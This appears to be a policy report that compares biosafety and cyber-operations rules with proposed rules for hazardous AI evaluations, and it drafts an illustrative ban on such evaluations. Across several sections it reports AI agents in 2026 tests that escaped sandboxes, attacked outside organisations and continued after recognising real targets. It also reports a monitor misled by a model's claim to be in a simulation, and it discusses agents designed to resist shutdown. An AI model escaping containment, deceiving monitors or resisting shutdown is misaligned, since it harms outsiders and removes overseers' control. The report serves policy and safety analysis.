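The next major pause began only after the experiments that prompted it had been done. In 2011 two research teams announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that flu researchers then voluntarily stopped this work, planning to resume after 60 days, but did not do so until early 2013. The virologist Wain-Hobson complains in *The Fauci factor* that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand, and that officials commissioned a large study only after the controversy began.

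In October 2014 the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments that could make influenza or two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous. Accidents at federal laboratories had increased the pressure to act. In one, government scientists sent anthrax samples to laboratories with weaker precautions because they wrongly believed the bacteria were dead. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, though none became ill. Anthropic and Irregular made a similar mistake when they relied on their test environments being offline.

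### From a review panel to a ban

The funding pause ended in December 2017, when a panel in the US health department began to review the riskiest proposals. According to Reason (2025), the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. The agencies that funded the research decided which projects to send to the panel, so they were partly judging their own work.

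The Biden administration published a broader policy in 2024. It avoided the term "gain of function" because that term was vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The policy would have required both the university and the health department to review the most dangerous projects, though the agencies would still have decided which projects needed this tougher review. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would learn few details about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller (2024)).

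The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH suspended funding for work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research". Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that the suspension paused 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

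The U.S. government's replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and came more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for experiments that meet two conditions. The experiment must aim at, achieve or have a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, which include making a biological agent more harmful or easier to spread and recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". If an experiment might meet these conditions, an independent body has to review it first.

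Most of this system is not yet working. One passage of the policy gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance, which would have ended on 17 November, and another gives them 180 days. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes that includes items from mid-November, shows the flagged projects as still paused while NIH prepares its own requirements. The pause began in May 2025 and has therefore lasted about a year and a half, mainly because officials have not finished the rules for ending it. An AI moratorium could also drag on unless the people imposing it decide at the start what would end it.

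### Safety levels for laboratories and for AI tests

American laboratories use four biosafety levels, each with stricter precautions than the one below. The level depends on the organism and on what the researchers plan to do with it. There is no agreed equivalent for AI evaluations, but one might look like this:

| Level | Biological work and precautions | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill; ordinary good practice | A weak model doing a hacking exercise on an isolated machine |
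| 2 | Organisms that cause moderately serious disease; trained staff and restricted access | A stronger model with its safeguards on, in a sealed cyber range that the tester has checked |
| 3 | Organisms that can cause serious disease through the air; controlled airflow and tighter access | A capable model without safeguards, inside two sandboxes, with a monitor that can stop the run |
| 4 | Organisms that often kill and may have no treatment; complete isolation, such as sealed suits | A model that might defeat software barriers, on machines with no physical link to other networks |

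Anthropic borrowed the idea in 2023 for its AI Safety Levels, but those set the overall protections a model needed, not the conditions for a particular test. *Benchmarking Biosafety in Generative Protein Design* instead uses it to sort requests to protein-design models into benign, ambiguous and malicious layers. In a pilot, the model tested refused none of the requests.

Biologists usually know which organism they are handling, but evaluators test a model because they don't yet know what it can do. A new model should therefore start at a high containment level, as it would under staged access.

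Precautions can fail even at a high level, as the anthrax accident showed, so institutions also have to report failures. NIH (2026) has proposed that they report every incident at levels 3 and 4, including possible exposures. At level 2, they would report only some incidents, such as infections and releases that could endanger the community. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer testing a powerful model would have to report that its agents had reached the internet, even if they had harmed no one.

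### Who decides that an experiment is dangerous?

Review before the work begins can fail because somebody must first recognise that the experiment needs it. In 2022 NIH rebuked Boston University for not seeking permission to create a hybrid coronavirus. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) notes that the hybrid was less lethal to mice than the original Covid virus. But it was more lethal than Omicron, the milder variant the researchers had also used, so whether they had "enhanced" a virus depended on which of the two they compared the hybrid with. The university also argued that NIH had not directly paid for the experiment.

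Under earlier definitions, reviewers concentrated on pathogens that kill a large share of the people they infect, so the Covid virus would have been excluded. A government advisory board therefore proposed a broader scope, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported.

The 2026 policy covers a wide range of biological agents, and critics think it may now cover too much. Lipsitch told Science that the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would hamper work on infectious diseases (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Wain-Hobson welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, partly because no list could anticipate every dangerous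 experiment. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that all agencies use the same objective criteria.

Dangerous biological experiments are hard to define because reviewers must predict the results of experiments that nobody has done. A rule on hazardous AI tests could avoid part of this difficulty by focusing on the test setup. Nobody can be sure beforehand what a model will try, but testers can check which networks the model can reach and whether its safeguards are on.

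Under the 2026 policy, the lead researcher first states in writing whether a project falls within the definitions. If it might, a committee at the institution helps assess the risks and write a plan to reduce them. The committee must have at least five experts, none with a conflict of interest in the project, and the policy encourages institutions to include local residents. The independent federal body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

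Institutional committees know the laboratory and can visit it easily, but their members often work for the organisation that wants the project to go ahead. An AI developer could reduce this conflict of interest by giving outsiders a vote on risky tests. For example, a security engineer from a company like GitHub could represent the people an escaped agent might affect.

The independent body may also audit up to 25% of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous. If it picked a quarter at random, a researcher who had wrongly declared one project safe would have a 25% chance of being audited on it. With five such projects, the chance of at least one being audited would be about 76% (1 − 0.75⁵). Auditors could likewise sample the AI tests that developers had declared to be sealed.

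However, even an expedited biological review can take 30 days, far longer than Irregular usually has for a whole set of AI evaluations. Reviewers would therefore have to approve test environments in advance.

The 2026 policy also requires researchers to halt work immediately if it turns out to meet the definition of banned research, and to notify the funding agency within 24 hours. This rule would be easy to adapt for AI, with the affected outsiders also notified.

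### Enforcement through funding

The American system relies mainly on financial penalties, which are a serious threat to a university that depends on grants. An institution that breaks the 2026 policy can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for more life-sciences funding for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, so an institution that falsely certifies its work could face a fraud case.

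These rules do not cover companies that take no federal money. The policy only "strongly encouraged" such companies to adopt similar oversight, and it acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require legislation. Institutions that receive federal funds must report their privately funded work in this area every year. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy on laboratory safety from August, would go further and apply its rules to all covered research at any institution with NIH funding, regardless of who funds the research. NIH has not yet adopted the draft.

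Conditions on government funding would have less influence on leading AI developers, which get most of their money from investors and customers. A government could make safe testing a condition of its contracts and, like NIH, apply the condition to everything the developer does, but the developer could decline the contract.

Biosecurity officials can also regulate a supplier that researchers need. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested something dangerous. This screening was still voluntary in the United States in late 2025, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). From 13 July 2027, researchers with federal funding must buy from suppliers that follow the national screening policy, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to comply.

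Anthropic already does something similar in AI when it sets conditions for outside evaluators who want to test its unreleased models. This approach works less well for developers, because a company that tests its own model on its own computers doesn't need anyone else's permission. Setting conditions on those tests would probably require a law.

### Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors

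The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectorate. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and the United States, which had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, thought the weapons had little military value. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining, as Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

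Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the system would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

The American objection had a technical basis. Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention can watch a country destroy its stockpile, but a biological weapons programme does not need one, because it can grow the agent from a small sample. It can also use the same equipment as a vaccine factory, so an inspector would often have to judge what the owners intended.

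AI evaluations have this problem too, since a laboratory might use the same model and cyber range to prepare a defence or an attack. An agreement that banned tests with an offensive purpose would lead to the same arguments about intentions. Inspectors could more easily judge whether a test environment was sealed, but they would still need the developer to let them in.

### Demonstrations that stop at the computer

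The 2026 policy does not generally prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents. Researchers who want to show that AI could help someone make a weapon therefore largely set their own limits.

In 2022 scientists at an American drug-discovery company redirected a drug-design model to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands, including known chemical weapons and new molecules it predicted would be more toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, notes that the scientists made none of them and withheld the operational details. The study showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but it did not confirm that the new molecules were as toxic as predicted.

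The study attracted wide attention as a warning without exposing anyone to a chemical, so there was little reason to test its predictions in a laboratory. However, publishing it still risked showing attackers what was possible.

A project led by Microsoft researchers dealt with that risk more thoroughly. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used openly available AI software to redesign toxins and other proteins of concern on a computer. When they tested the screening software used by DNA suppliers, it did not reliably flag the new versions. The team worked with the suppliers on fixes, after which the software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

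Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team kept the weakness secret until suppliers had widely adopted the fixes. The team asked government agencies and biosecurity organisations what to publish. Some wanted full openness so that others could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. The journal Science accepted a compromise in which the nonprofit IBBIS holds the sensitive data and code in several tiers. Researchers must state who they are and what they want the material for, a committee of experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement before they receive anything.

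This approach suits a flaw that a few known companies can fix. It would be harder to use for a general hacking ability, which might threaten millions of organisations that nobody could warn privately. But evaluators could store transcripts of dangerous tests in the same way, instead of having to either publish or hide them.

Other proposals would restrict information or tools before anyone misuses them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* proposes limits on access to a narrow set of pathogen data. It builds on an appeal that more than 100 researchers endorsed after the 50th anniversary of Asilomar. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would set access to each tool according to its risk.

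Wittmann's team never made the redesigned toxins, so nobody knew whether they would work. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues studied that question in the laboratory, using safe proteins in place of the dangerous ones.

### A laboratory trial with harmless stand-ins

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI would help beginners with difficult laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little experience worked on five tasks representing parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus, and participants practised the parts separately without ever combining them into a complete process.

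The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off, but this added little danger for outsiders because the models could only give advice and the participants worked with harmless material in a level 2 laboratory.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

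The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it can't show whether a beginner could manage a whole project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst that advanced AI could do.

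The trial is a much better example of how to run a potentially dangerous test. An ethics board approved the plan, and every participant had safety training and gave written consent. A separate board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the paper and authorised it. That board was not fully independent, because two of the trial's funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a seat on it.

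Even with these precautions, the trial was too slow to keep up with AI. The last session was in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026. By then, developers had released more capable models. A developer that needs an answer before a release would have to start with faster computer-based tests and use a trial like this to check how well those tests predict what people can do.

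## Do the rules on state cyber operations already cover uncontrolled demonstrations?

Governments have negotiated about hacking for more than two decades, and some of the rules they accept could apply to a hazardous AI test, though nobody wrote them for AI. The rules are clearest about a state that deliberately causes destruction in another country, and much less clear about accidents like those of 2026.

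### Losing control of an operation

An uncontrolled operation is a hacking operation or test whose spread or effects its operator cannot limit or stop. One of the earliest began on 2 November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was.

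Morris did not want the program to attract attention, so he made it check each machine for an existing copy before installing another. He worried that administrators would fake a copy to keep it out, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, because a machine that the program tried to enter 70 times would collect about ten extra copies, each using computing power and looking for more machines. Within a day, the worm (a self-spreading program) had reached thousands of computers, about a tenth of those on the internet. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

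NotPetya, a malicious program that the United States and Britain blamed on the Russian military, did far more damage in June 2017. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to their accounting software and then spread by itself around the world. *Liên hợp quốc*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Ngày Nay, puts the cost to businesses at more than $10 billion. That figure can only be rough, because many victims never published their losses.

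An operator can lose control of an operation's spread and still limit its effects. Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, turned up on many unrelated computers in 2010, but it sabotaged only equipment that matched its target, so most of the other infected machines suffered little. According to War on the Rocks, its spread led some observers to conclude that nobody could control offensive cyber operations.

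In its 2007 Aurora test, the US government demonstrated a cyber danger without putting outsiders' power supply at risk. Engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory used remote commands to make a large diesel generator shake itself to pieces, destroying only the laboratory's own equipment. CNN broadcast a video of the smoking generator that September, and it became a standard example of how hackers could do physical damage. The video also showed attackers that such damage was possible.

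The AI incidents of 2026 were less controlled than Aurora and more controlled than the Morris worm. The testers could stop the agents by switching off the models they depended on, but only once the testers knew that something had gone wrong.

### What binds states now

Under the principle of sovereignty, a state may not exercise power on another's territory without permission. It is hard to say when hacking breaks this rule. The best-known guide is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 book by legal experts whom NATO's cyber defence centre brought together. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations*, a 2025 study by the German think tank Interface, discusses one of the manual's clearer examples, in which an agent violates a country's sovereignty by entering it and using a USB stick to infect a computer there.

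States disagree about whether remote intrusions violate sovereignty. France considers that another state can violate French sovereignty by penetrating French systems, while Britain does not accept that sovereignty creates a separate rule against hacking. The *Tallinn Manual* says that international law does not prohibit espionage as such, so a state can often argue that an intrusion was lawful if it caused no damage.

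Due diligence is a state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* argues that the same duty binds states in cyberspace but that nobody has ever applied it there. Its main example is the fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which operate at well-known locations and have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020.

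Not every government agrees that due diligence is binding in cyberspace. Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet done enough to establish it as a legal rule there, partly because they had described it as a voluntary norm.

The law of armed conflict comes closest to prohibiting uncontrolled operations. It forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Using an agent in an attack could therefore be illegal if the agent might ignore its instructions and spread to civilian systems, however carefully its operator chose the first target. But this law applies only during an armed conflict, and most demonstrations would happen in peacetime. Even during a conflict, an operation generally has to cause injury or damage to count as an "attack".

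In 2015, a group of government experts proposed eleven voluntary norms, which the UN later confirmed. CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026* calls them the most relevant international framework for cybersecurity. Under these norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure, harm the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents, or let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. States should also help when another country's critical infrastructure is under attack and encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.

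The norm on critical infrastructure covers activity that "intentionally damages" such infrastructure or "otherwise impairs" its use. A state whose agent broke into a power company by mistake could argue that the break-in was unintentional. Interface also points out that countries define critical infrastructure for themselves and that some keep the list secret. German law counts only some hospitals as critical infrastructure, so a literal reading of the norm could leave smaller German hospitals unprotected, although disrupting one could kill patients.

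### Three cases

The following cases test how far these rules go. "Forbidden" refers to international law, and the voluntary norms may ask for more.

| Case | Clearly forbidden | Disputed | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state releases an agent to impress a rival | Causing deaths or serious destruction; in war, an attack whose effects it cannot limit | Entering the rival's networks without damaging them | Building and owning the agent |
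| A company's evaluation damages a foreign hospital | A test that a government directed at the hospital | Whether the company's government had to prevent an accident | The company itself, except under domestic law |
| A state tests on its own networks and the effects spread | Knowingly letting serious damage abroad continue | Accidental damage abroad | The test, if its effects stay inside the country |

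Suppose a state sends an AI agent into a rival's military network, where it leaves a message and damages nothing. The rival could complain that this violated its sovereignty, and the first state could answer that governments routinely spy on each other. The UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as the use of force, but a display of ability does not normally count as a threat unless the state connects it to a demand.

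However, the rival might react to the display with alarm. Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021) explain in *Responsible Cyber Offense* that spies and attackers often use the same methods to enter a network, so the victim may not be able to tell which it faces. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security Existing and potential threats* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that a UN expert group's 2013 report already warned of mistaken attribution and unintended escalation. An agent that strayed into systems connected to nuclear command would be especially dangerous, because leaders might have only minutes to decide what it was doing.

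If the agent spread to a third country and damaged a port there, the state that released it would probably be responsible. Under the general law on state responsibility, a state must answer for what its officials do, even when they exceed their orders. No court has decided whether the same applies to an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, but a state that chose to release the agent would have a weak case for denying responsibility.

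One existing duty could apply before the release. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review, while developing a new weapon, whether it would break international law. Reviewers could check whether the operator can limit the agent's effects. But a state could say that an agent for espionage or signalling is not a weapon, and governments often keep these reviews secret. The United States has not joined the protocol, although its military reviews new weapons under its own policy.

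The rules are weaker when a company's evaluation goes wrong. A private company's actions do not normally count as those of its government, and international law places few direct duties on the company. A hospital whose systems failed would have to rely mainly on domestic computer-crime and negligence laws, probably in a foreign court. The closest real case so far is California's allegation that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026.

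The hospital's government could still demand that the company's government pay, and an old pollution dispute would help its argument. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms across the American border. The two governments went to arbitration, and the tribunal held Canada responsible even though nobody had meant to harm the farms. It also set limits on the smelter's future emissions.

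But the smelter had been polluting for years, and Canada knew it. An AI evaluation can cause harm in an afternoon, before the tester notices. After the disclosures of 2026, a government that hosts leading laboratories cannot say it did not know that such tests go wrong, but it could say it did not know about a particular test. If general knowledge is enough to trigger the duty of due diligence, such a government should already be requiring safer tests. If the government must know about the particular test, the duty would mostly require it to help stop the harm and find out what happened.

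The answer changes if the tester is part of the state. Britain could be responsible, for example, if one of AISI's AI agents shut down a hospital abroad. A government could also be responsible for a test it instructed a contractor to run. This gives governments a legal reason to be at least as careful as private laboratories.

These rules do not prevent a state from starting a test on its own networks. If the agent crosses a border, the state cannot claim that someone else ran the test, and it must try to stop the damage once it knows about it. It is much less certain whether the accident itself broke the law. States that reject a separate rule on sovereignty in cyberspace would probably say it did not if the damage was minor, and the norm on critical infrastructure can be read the same way.

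No rule on cyber tests is as strict as the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty's rule against spreading radioactive debris across borders, which covers accidents too. If the agent harmed only the state's own citizens, other governments would have little basis to object under the rules described here.

### Where the UN process stands

States mainly discuss these rules at the UN. After six expert groups and two longer working groups, they agreed in July 2025 to create a permanent forum. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes it as the first lasting home for cyber diplomacy. According to the research organisation IISD, the second working group's final report also noted a need to ensure the safety and security of AI systems.

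The new forum, called the Global Mechanism, held its first full session from 20 to 24 July 2026. Its members discussed threats on the first two days. OpenAI disclosed on the second day that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but most delegations had probably written their statements by then.

States talked about AI mainly as a tool for attackers. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary of the session, reports that they described it as a "force multiplier" that speeds up hacking and makes it easier for less skilled groups. In EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), the European Union warned that attackers use new models to exploit software flaws almost as soon as they discover them. The Netherlands said the growing use of AI agents was accelerating such threats. None of these warnings is about a careful tester who loses control of a model.

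The Global Mechanism may leave that problem to others. New Zealand told the session that several other UN processes were already dealing with AI governance and that the forum should not duplicate them, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. One of those processes, the UN's scientific panel of 40 independent experts on AI, later made the Hugging Face attack the subject of its first brief, in September. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reports the panel's view that a local failure could spread across borders and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

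A group under the UN's telecommunications agency is also working on how to identify AI agents and decide whether to trust them (The News International's *UN agency launches group to make AI agents trustworthy*). Its work could help a victim find out whose agent had broken in. But neither the scientific panel nor the telecommunications group negotiates how states should behave, and the forum that does so has not adopted any rule on AI agents.

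The forum's next chance to address this is when its two thematic groups meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. One group covers emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure, which is broad enough to include an evaluation that escapes into a hospital's systems.

Progress will probably be slow. Chernenko reports that Russia and some other countries want legally binding rules, while most Western states, led by the United States, want voluntary ones. The forum works by consensus, and the advocacy group Global Partners Digital (2026) warns that progress will slow if members treat consensus as unanimity. Governments have also limited outside expertise. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, found that they had blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part. Russia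 objected to 43 of them, and European countries rejected some Russian applicants.

### Rules for hacking responsibly

Some specialists have given up on persuading states to stop hacking and want them to do it more carefully. Adams and colleagues compare two campaigns that became public around the start of 2021. Russian hackers broke into thousands of organisations through SolarWinds software, but disabled almost all of their backdoors without using them. Chinese hackers installed backdoors on hundreds of thousands of Microsoft Exchange servers and protected them with easily guessed passwords. Adams and colleagues consider the Russian operation more responsible, because the Chinese one left its victims open to any criminal.

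They propose that states should:

- test their tools thoroughly before use, including on cyber ranges;
- choose targets carefully, and avoid dangerous places such as medical devices even as stepping stones to something else;
- give self-spreading code clear boundaries, make it check where it is before acting, and keep the ability to stop it at all times;
- record what their operators do, so that superiors can review it.

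Laboratories now follow similar rules when they define a test's scope, monitor a run and prepare to stop it. Adams and colleagues wrote for governments. Lohn (2025) observes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that governments are the only attackers that can claim a legitimate use for offensive hacking. A laboratory cannot claim a legitimate reason to hack a stranger's computer, so it should meet a standard at least as strict as the one for governments.

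Interface describes seven "red flags" that should lead the victim of a state-backed operation to respond firmly. One is causing injury or death, whatever the operator intended. Another is losing operational control, either because self-spreading malware cannot be reliably stopped or because a government does not properly supervise its contractors. The loss-of-control flag would apply to a state that released an agent it could not stop, even if the agent had done little damage. It would not obviously apply to a private laboratory's accident, because the red flags concern operations that a state at least encourages.

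There is good reason to doubt that states will follow either set of rules. In *When Do Cyber Campaigns Cross a Line?*, Uren (2025) does not think that the people who plan cyber operations "really care about norms", though their governments do care about political consequences and retaliation. Interface largely agrees, and intends its red flags to make retaliation more predictable. Uren considers loss of control one of the more promising flags because no government wants a contractor to start a crisis by accident.

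States may have learned restraint from NotPetya. As of December 2025, Uren knew of no comparable disaster since 2017, though better defences or luck could also explain that. The Exchange campaign, four years after NotPetya, showed that at least one major power was still willing to break into computers indiscriminately.

Even a state that wanted to follow the rules might resist building a kill switch into its malware. In May 2017 a researcher largely halted WannaCry, another worm, by registering a web address that it checked before spreading. An attacker would see that kind of switch as a design fault, because anyone who finds it can use it. A state could try to build one that only it can operate, but it would then have to reach every copy in time.

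### What autonomous agents change

If an ordinary worm is coded to attack only one kind of machine, a programmer can read that condition and check it on a test range, as Stuxnet's developers presumably did. Some of an AI agent's limits are written instructions, and the 2026 tests showed that a model can read them, recognise that its target is real and continue anyway. Adams and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "a smarter worm is a safer worm". That is true if the extra intelligence is used to avoid the wrong targets, but a clever agent may also find reasons to attack them.

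Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a 2025 campaign in which Chinese state-backed hackers targeted about 30 organisations. The next step would be an agent that works inside a network for weeks without contacting its operator, since regular messages could give it away. The operator could not monitor or correct the agent, which would need to be good at resisting attempts to shut it down. That resistance could also make it hard for the state that built the agent to stop it.

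A second AI model could travel with the agent, monitor it and shut it down if it strayed from its mission. But two models can make the same mistake, as Anthropic found when a monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation. Ending the operation whenever the monitor was unsure would be safer, but the state would lose some missions that would otherwise have succeeded.

Testing before use also becomes more dangerous, because an agent may escape the test range. A government that followed the advice of Adams and colleagues would run many such tests, most of them in secret, and an escape from a military range could be far worse than those of 2026. Rules for responsible hacking therefore need to cover tests as well as operations.

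States could start with duties that do not require them to reveal their tools. They could require a minister to approve the release of any agent that works without supervision, and a person to watch every operation that might destroy physical equipment. They could also agree on a way to warn each other when they lose control of an agent, such as through the UN's existing directory of contacts for cyber incidents. A warning would be embarrassing and might expose a secret operation, so a government would be tempted to delay it. The government would have more reason to warn promptly if it expected the victim to treat a prompt warning as evidence of an accident.

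## What would a ban on hazardous demonstrations say, and could it be checked?

Existing rules on state hacking do not clearly cover a test that gets out of control by accident, and most rules on companies' evaluations are voluntary. A ban on hazardous tests and demonstrations would have to define what testers may not do, what precautions they must take to protect outsiders, and what they must report afterwards. Other governments and laboratories would also need a way to check whether testers were complying.

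### An illustrative rule

The following draft is an illustration, and no government or company has proposed it. It could be part of a norm or a treaty. A "tester" is any organisation that builds the test environment, runs the test or supplies the model. An "outsider" is any person or organisation that has not agreed to take part.

1. A tester must not use an AI agent to break into an outsider's systems, disrupt them, take data from them or deceive an outsider, whether the purpose is to measure the agent, train it or show others what it can do.
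2. A tester must not release an agent that copies itself to other machines, except in an environment with no connection to outside networks.
3. Before running an agent that can break into computer networks without human help, a tester must list the systems it may reach, check that it can reach no others, and arrange to monitor every run. The tester must stop a run as soon as the agent leaves its scope.
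4. A tester that learns its agent has affected an outsider must preserve the records, tell the outsider within 24 hours and report to an agreed body within 72 hours.
5. Rule 1 does not apply to security research that the target's owner has authorised in writing, or to a state's tests on its own systems, as long as the effects reach nobody else.

Rules 1 and 4 depend on effects because the ban is meant to protect outsiders. They cover deception as well as hacking because AISI's agents put pressure on a real maintainer without breaking into anything the maintainer owned. Reading a public web page, downloading a tool or running a simple scan for weaknesses would not count as an effect. However, an agent that scanned unlisted systems would have left its scope, and the tester would have to stop it. If every scan required a notification, Anthropic would have had to contact about 9,000 owners over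 a single run, and the few serious warnings might have been lost among the rest.

Rule 2 bans a type of act regardless of its effects. Morris could not stop his worm in 1988 once it was spreading, so a rule that applied only after evidence of harm would have come too late. An owner's consent is not enough either, since it covers only that owner's machines and the agent might not stay on them.

Rule 3 applies only above a certain level of capability, so that a small company testing a simple chatbot does not need a monitored cyber range. But a tester may not know whether a new model is above that level until after testing it. The draft would therefore need a presumption that a new model is covered if its predecessor was, or if it performs better than its predecessor on ordinary coding tasks. A capability threshold also could not replace the other rules, because a weak model with an open connection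 can still harm someone.

The list in rule 3 has to name particular systems. For example, a tester could list a site that agents need for downloading tools and block everything else, but could not list "the internet".

The 24-hour deadline in rule 4 is short because anyone who has a stolen password can use it until the owner changes it. The longer deadline for the official report matches New York's RAISE Act and gives the tester time to find out what happened. Every organisation involved has these duties, so that a developer and an evaluator don't each assume the other has checked the connection or called the victim.

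The exception for authorised research would allow the university test with ARTEMIS, and the one for states would allow something like the Aurora generator test. But a state's "own systems" should not include a public hospital that is treating patients, because the patients have not agreed to take part, even though the state may own the computers.

The draft does not exempt a test just because it would be very informative. An evaluator who wanted to know how a model treats strangers would have to recruit volunteers, and some findings might be impossible to obtain. But an exception for valuable research would be hard to limit, since nearly every tester believes their research is valuable.

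### The 2026 incidents under the draft

| Test | Forbidden as planned? | Did the tester neglect a precaution? | Did it tell the victim within 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal evaluation | No | Yes. It let a run continue in June after an alert, and did not run its reasoning monitor in July | Yes, on the day it confirmed the link to Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models, with Irregular | No | Yes. Neither company checked the connection | No. Anthropic took about three days, and could not reach one of the three organisations at first |
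| AISI's evaluation | Yes, because it gave agents the open internet | Yes. It had no live monitoring | Unclear. GitHub heard within a week |

The draft would have forbidden only AISI's test before it started. OpenAI and Irregular planned sealed tests, which the draft allows, so their breaches would have been failures to check, monitor or stop the tests.

None of the three incidents would have broken rule 1, because none of the testers was trying to attack an outsider. A ban modelled closely on the anti-satellite pledge, which covers only deliberate tests, would therefore have permitted all three.

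The opposite approach is to prohibit the outcome, as the 1963 nuclear treaty does with debris that crosses a border. All of the incidents would then have been violations, however careful the tester was. This rule is simpler and gives testers the strongest reason to take care, but anyone reporting an incident would be admitting a violation, which would discourage searches like Anthropic's.

The draft is a compromise between these two approaches. A tester that takes every precaution and still has an escape breaks no rule and only has to report it. If OpenAI had monitored its July evaluation properly and stopped it when the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, it would only have had to report the escape. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police might also have required only a report, since such a small model could fall below the capability threshold in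 rule 3.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that AISI was resuming most of its testing, with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring. This suggests that a government body can meet something like rule 3 after about two months' work, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. A small nonprofit might need much longer.

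### Why states rarely agree to be watched

A state that accepts limits on its weapons wants proof that its rivals are keeping to them too. Inspections could provide it, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that they are also the main obstacle to arms control, because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A workable deal has to give inspectors enough access to detect cheating without making the inspected state less safe, and often no level of access does both.

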